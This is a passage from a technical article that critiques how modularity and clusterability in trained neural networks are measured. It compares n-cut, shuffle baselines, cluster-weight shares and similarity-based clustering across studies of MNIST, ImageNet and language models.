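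The table shows results for pruned MNIST networks. The second column gives $k-1$, the n-cut when each cluster contains as much weight as expected under the standard null. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training.

| Clusters | $k-1$ | Trained | Its shuffles | Trained with dropout | Its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
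| 7 | 6 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.71 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.14 | 7.40 | 6.69 | 7.42 |
| 12 | 11 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 8.35 | 9.25 |

The shuffled copies have n-cuts well below $k-1$ even though shuffling destroys any modules that training produced. With four clusters and no dropout, the trained networks' n-cuts are 1.00 below $k-1$, and those of their shuffled copies are 0.96 below it. Most of the apparent clusterability therefore comes from the layers, the distribution of weights and the search for clusters.

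With two clusters, none of the 40 trained networks in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. A likely explanation is that the algorithm separated early layers from late ones. In a fully connected network of this shape with equal weights, cutting after the first hidden layer gives an n-cut of 0.337, close to the observed values, while a lengthwise split gives 1. Shuffling weights within layers does not change the n-cut of any division into whole layers. If the algorithm did divide the networks this way, the test could not have detected parallel modules.

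With four or more clusters, nearly all the pruned networks in these tests had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles. The shuffles keep the layers, so layering alone doesn't explain this result. Filan and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They compared each network with 100 shuffles, using 12 clusters.

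| Network | n-cut | Mean of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Every network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles, but the differences were small for the last three. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut by far, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffles had almost the same n-cut, so training added little modularity beyond what the architecture provided.

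### When absolute and relative clusterability disagree

The absolute and relative measures can give opposite results. Training with $L_1$ regularization, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights, lowered the n-cut of unpruned MNIST networks from 10.02 to 9.06, making them more clusterable by the absolute measure. But their shuffles averaged 6.50, so by the relative measure the regularized networks were much less clusterable than their shuffles. After pruning, the gap was even larger, with an n-cut of 10.06 for the trained networks and 2.72 for their shuffles.

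A likely reason is that layer shuffles do not preserve neuron strengths. Suppose a weight layer has four senders and four receivers, but only four connections, all of equal weight, linking two of the senders to two of the receivers. The best division of these four connected neurons into two clusters has an n-cut of 1. Shuffling the matrix can place the connections in 1,820 ways, and in 1,200 of them the connections form at least two separate pieces, so the n-cut falls to 0. The shuffles therefore look more modular than the original network because they spread its connections over more neurons. If the shuffle also keeps each neuron's number of connections, only the original arrangement is possible and the difference disappears.

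An $L_1$ penalty can concentrate weight on a few neurons in this way. Filan and colleagues also found that very small, nearly disconnected groups produced n-cuts near zero in some networks trained with an $L_2$ penalty, which penalizes squared weights. They retrained those networks because they thought the scores did not reflect the rest of the network.

The raw n-cut and its reduction relative to the shuffles also gave conflicting results on a task designed to encourage modules. Each image contained two pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures had the same label, so either half was enough to classify the image. In the other, the network had to add the two labels, so processing the halves separately might help. Pruned Fashion-MNIST networks had a higher n-cut on the addition task (8.64 against 8.45), which suggests weaker modules, but also a slightly larger reduction relative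 to the shuffles (0.41 against 0.35), which suggests stronger ones. On MNIST, both measures suggested stronger modules on the addition task, with a reduction of 0.72 against 0.11 on the same-label task.

Two further experiments suggest that the relative result reflects something the networks learned. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Ten networks trained without dropout on a smaller set of random images did memorize the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffles.

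The pruned networks were also more clusterable than the copies in which Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights, so the pruning pattern alone does not explain the result. Neuron strengths might still explain part of it, and copies that preserve strengths could test this. Finding out whether the clusters are parallel subnetworks or blocks of layers would also require a search with a layer-respecting null.

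### Repairing the search instead of the null

Soligo and colleagues could see a separate strand for each axis of movement in their grid-world networks, but the Louvain method with the standard null split the strands into pieces. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers penalized long connections and periodically moved neurons within their layers to shorten the strongest connections.

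Besides the null's conflict with layer-wise wiring, they identify a problem in the input layer. One input often connects strongly to many hidden neurons, and the Louvain method can group the input and those neurons into a module that spans only one weight layer. In one task, both navigation modules also depended on the input that identified the target key, which made the modules harder to separate.

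Their repair keeps the standard null in the initial search and then merges neighboring modules. In one version, the search leaves out the inputs and afterwards assigns each to the module with which it has the strongest connections. To decide which modules to merge, the procedure adds two measures:

- Isolation is the weight inside a module divided by all the weight that touches it, averaged over modules.
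- Correlation alignment is the similarity between the modules found from the weights and those found from correlations between neurons' activity. It equals 1 for identical partitions and averages about 0 for random ones.

At each step, the procedure makes the merger that raises the sum most, and it stops when no merger raises it. Soligo and colleagues report that merging standard Louvain modules raised isolation by 16.8% and correlation alignment by 33.7%, but their data show that these are differences in percentage points. Average isolation rose from 0.72 to 0.89, and average alignment more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.65. Leaving the inputs out of the initial search raised isolation by another 2.4 points but lowered alignment by 1.6 points.

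These gains show that merging improves the two measures, but it was explicitly designed to do so and could not lower their sum. Isolation is also not corrected for chance, and it shares the bias towards blocks of layers. In the uniform stack with four neuron layers, splitting the network by depth gives an isolation of 1/2, while splitting it lengthwise gives 1/3. The alignment measure offers some protection against this bias, because activity correlations can link neurons in distant layers.

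A layer-wise null would address the problem earlier, because partitions would no longer score higher for cutting separate strands crosswise. It would not determine which module an input belongs to when both modules use it.

The best evidence for the final modules comes from interventions that don't use a null. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by replacing its parameters with large negative values. In a three-dimensional task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a two-dimensional task with a strong penalty, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the reductions were less even, at 91% for one module and 42% for the other. The modules had the expected roles in these networks, even though the procedure that found them started from an unsuitable null.

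### The share of weight inside clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, avoid connections between distant layers by measuring one weight matrix at a time. They divide the senders and receivers into $k$ matched clusters and calculate

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside matched clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

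They chose this measure over $Q$ partly because they regard $Q$ as a score for unweighted graphs. The version of $Q$ that uses strengths handles weighted graphs, so this objection is not decisive. Their measure has the advantage that they can include it directly in training, and squaring penalizes large weights between clusters especially heavily.

One study compares $C$ with $1/k$, its value when weights are spread evenly across $k$ clusters of equal size. For a network trained to classify small photographs, $C$ was about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with a null value of 0.5. The study found a similar pattern in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

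| Clusters | $1/k$ | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning for modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not produce modular networks. But $1/k$ is the wrong baseline if the clusters differ in size. If one of two clusters contains 80% of the senders and 80% of the receivers, evenly spread weights would give $C = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so a value of 0.6 would be below chance even though it exceeds $1/k$. We can correct for cluster sizes and strong neurons by replacing $1/k$ with the share expected from the neurons' strengths, calculated from squared weights. The difference between $C$ and this share is Barber's bipartite score for the squared weights.

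$C$ also depends on how sender clusters are paired with receiver clusters. The published algorithm clusters senders and receivers separately and lists no step for pairing them. If the pairing were arbitrary, even a matrix with $k$ equal and completely separate modules would have an average $C$ of $1/k$. A search that maximizes Barber's score would better test whether the original networks were modular, because it assigns senders and receivers to modules jointly.

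The high values after fine-tuning are easier to interpret because Golechha and colleagues fixed clusters of equal size before this training. This makes $1/k$ a reasonable baseline, and a value above 0.94 means that little squared weight remains between clusters. However, each matrix has its own clusters, and they note that modules can be several layers deep only if each neuron has the same cluster in its incoming and outgoing matrices. The layer-wise score also requires this.

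### Similarity within one layer

Another way to avoid impossible connections is to link neurons in the same layer if they behave similarly. *Clustering units in neural networks* does this for more than 300 networks trained on MNIST. Its upstream measures compare how two neurons respond to inputs, for example by the correlation of their activity. Its downstream measures compare how changes in the two neurons affect the output or the training loss. There are four measures, each used with and without normalization, so every hidden layer has eight similarity graphs. The researchers searched each graph for the partition with the highest $Q$.

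Any two neurons in a layer can be similar, so the only forbidden pairs in this graph are those of a neuron with itself. The score still uses the standard undirected null, in which the expected similarity of two neurons is proportional to the product of their total similarities. In a layer of 64 equally similar neurons, only 1/64 of the expected weight falls on the forbidden self-pairs.

Similarities between neurons are not independent. If two neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. The standard null doesn't account for this constraint, so groups of similar neurons can look more surprising than they are. *Clustering units in neural networks* itself questions whether a null based on random connections suits groups of similar neurons. The researchers also scored 100 untrained networks of each architecture, which shows whether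 training changed the score but doesn't change the null inside $Q$.

Dropout had the largest effect on $Q$, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They attribute this to redundancy, because dropout encouraged groups of neurons to behave like copies of one another. Such groups can produce a very high $Q$ even if they don't divide a task between them. For example, if a layer has four equal groups of identical neurons and no similarity between groups, $Q$ is close to 0.75. *Clustering units in neural networks* suggests that redundancy may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

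Upstream and downstream measures also produced different modules. Neurons that responded to similar inputs often had different effects on the output. The same null helped determine all the partitions, but this result does not concern the absolute level of $Q$. The multislice score can reveal a similar difference between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, measured modularity from similarities between neurons, without calculating $Q$. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four independent functions, each with its own input and output. For each layer, they compared the neurons' incoming weights, ignoring signs, and calculated eigenvalues of a matrix derived from these similarities. Four completely separate groups would produce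 four eigenvalues of 0, and the gap before the next eigenvalue shows how clear the groups are.

Adding noise of a fixed size to the neurons' activity produced no clear modules. Noise that grew with activity produced four modules, matching the structure of the task. This test is more convincing than a high $Q$ would be because the number of functions is known. Looking at one layer at a time also prevents blocks of layers from being counted as modules.

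Qian and colleagues scale each neuron's incoming weights to the same overall size before comparing them. This removes the arbitrary scale of the receiving neurons in a ReLU network, but a rescaled sending neuron can still dominate the comparison.

### What a graph of weights leaves out

A more basic objection to every null in this field is that weights don't measure information flow. A null changes how much weight we expect between two neurons, but we can't use it to determine whether a signal passes between them.

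A ReLU neuron with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero for every input in the data, so removing it would not change the network's outputs on those data. Its connections can still have large weights and affect the modularity score.

Connections that cancel each other can also lower the score without changing what the receivers get. Suppose sender group A connects to receiver group X with total weight 10, and group B connects to group Y with total weight 10. With no other connections, grouping A with X and B with Y gives a bipartite score of 0.50. If two senders in A that always have the same activity also connect to one receiver in Y, with weights +5 and −5, their signals cancel, and X and Y receive the same input as before. But the absolute weights between the modules now total 10, so the score falls to 0.22.

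*Clustering units in neural networks* notes, citing earlier research, that modules with few connections between them do not necessarily do different things. Golechha and colleagues trained the language model Gemma to form nearly separate clusters and found that the clusters hardly specialized by question type. In an image classifier trained for the same separation, some clusters specialized in particular labels, but so did clusters in a model without this training. Separating the weights did reduce the number of parameters the classifier needed for each label.

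Including activity in the graph would help with some of these cases, for example by multiplying each absolute weight by the average absolute activity of its sender. Silent neurons would then have no outgoing weight, and the layer-wise null would still apply because every connection would still join adjacent layers. The graph would still discard signs, so we could not use it to detect signals that cancel. Qian and colleagues use a related product of squared weights and activity as a training penalty.

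Two subnetworks with no connections between them can share a lot of information if their inputs are correlated, so measuring shared information directly does not show whether they communicate. For example, one might count ducks in a photograph while the other counts shadows. Changing the activity of one subnetwork and measuring the effect on the other would distinguish shared information from communication. This measure would still need a baseline that accounts for the layers, because an intervention in a feedforward network can affect only later layers.
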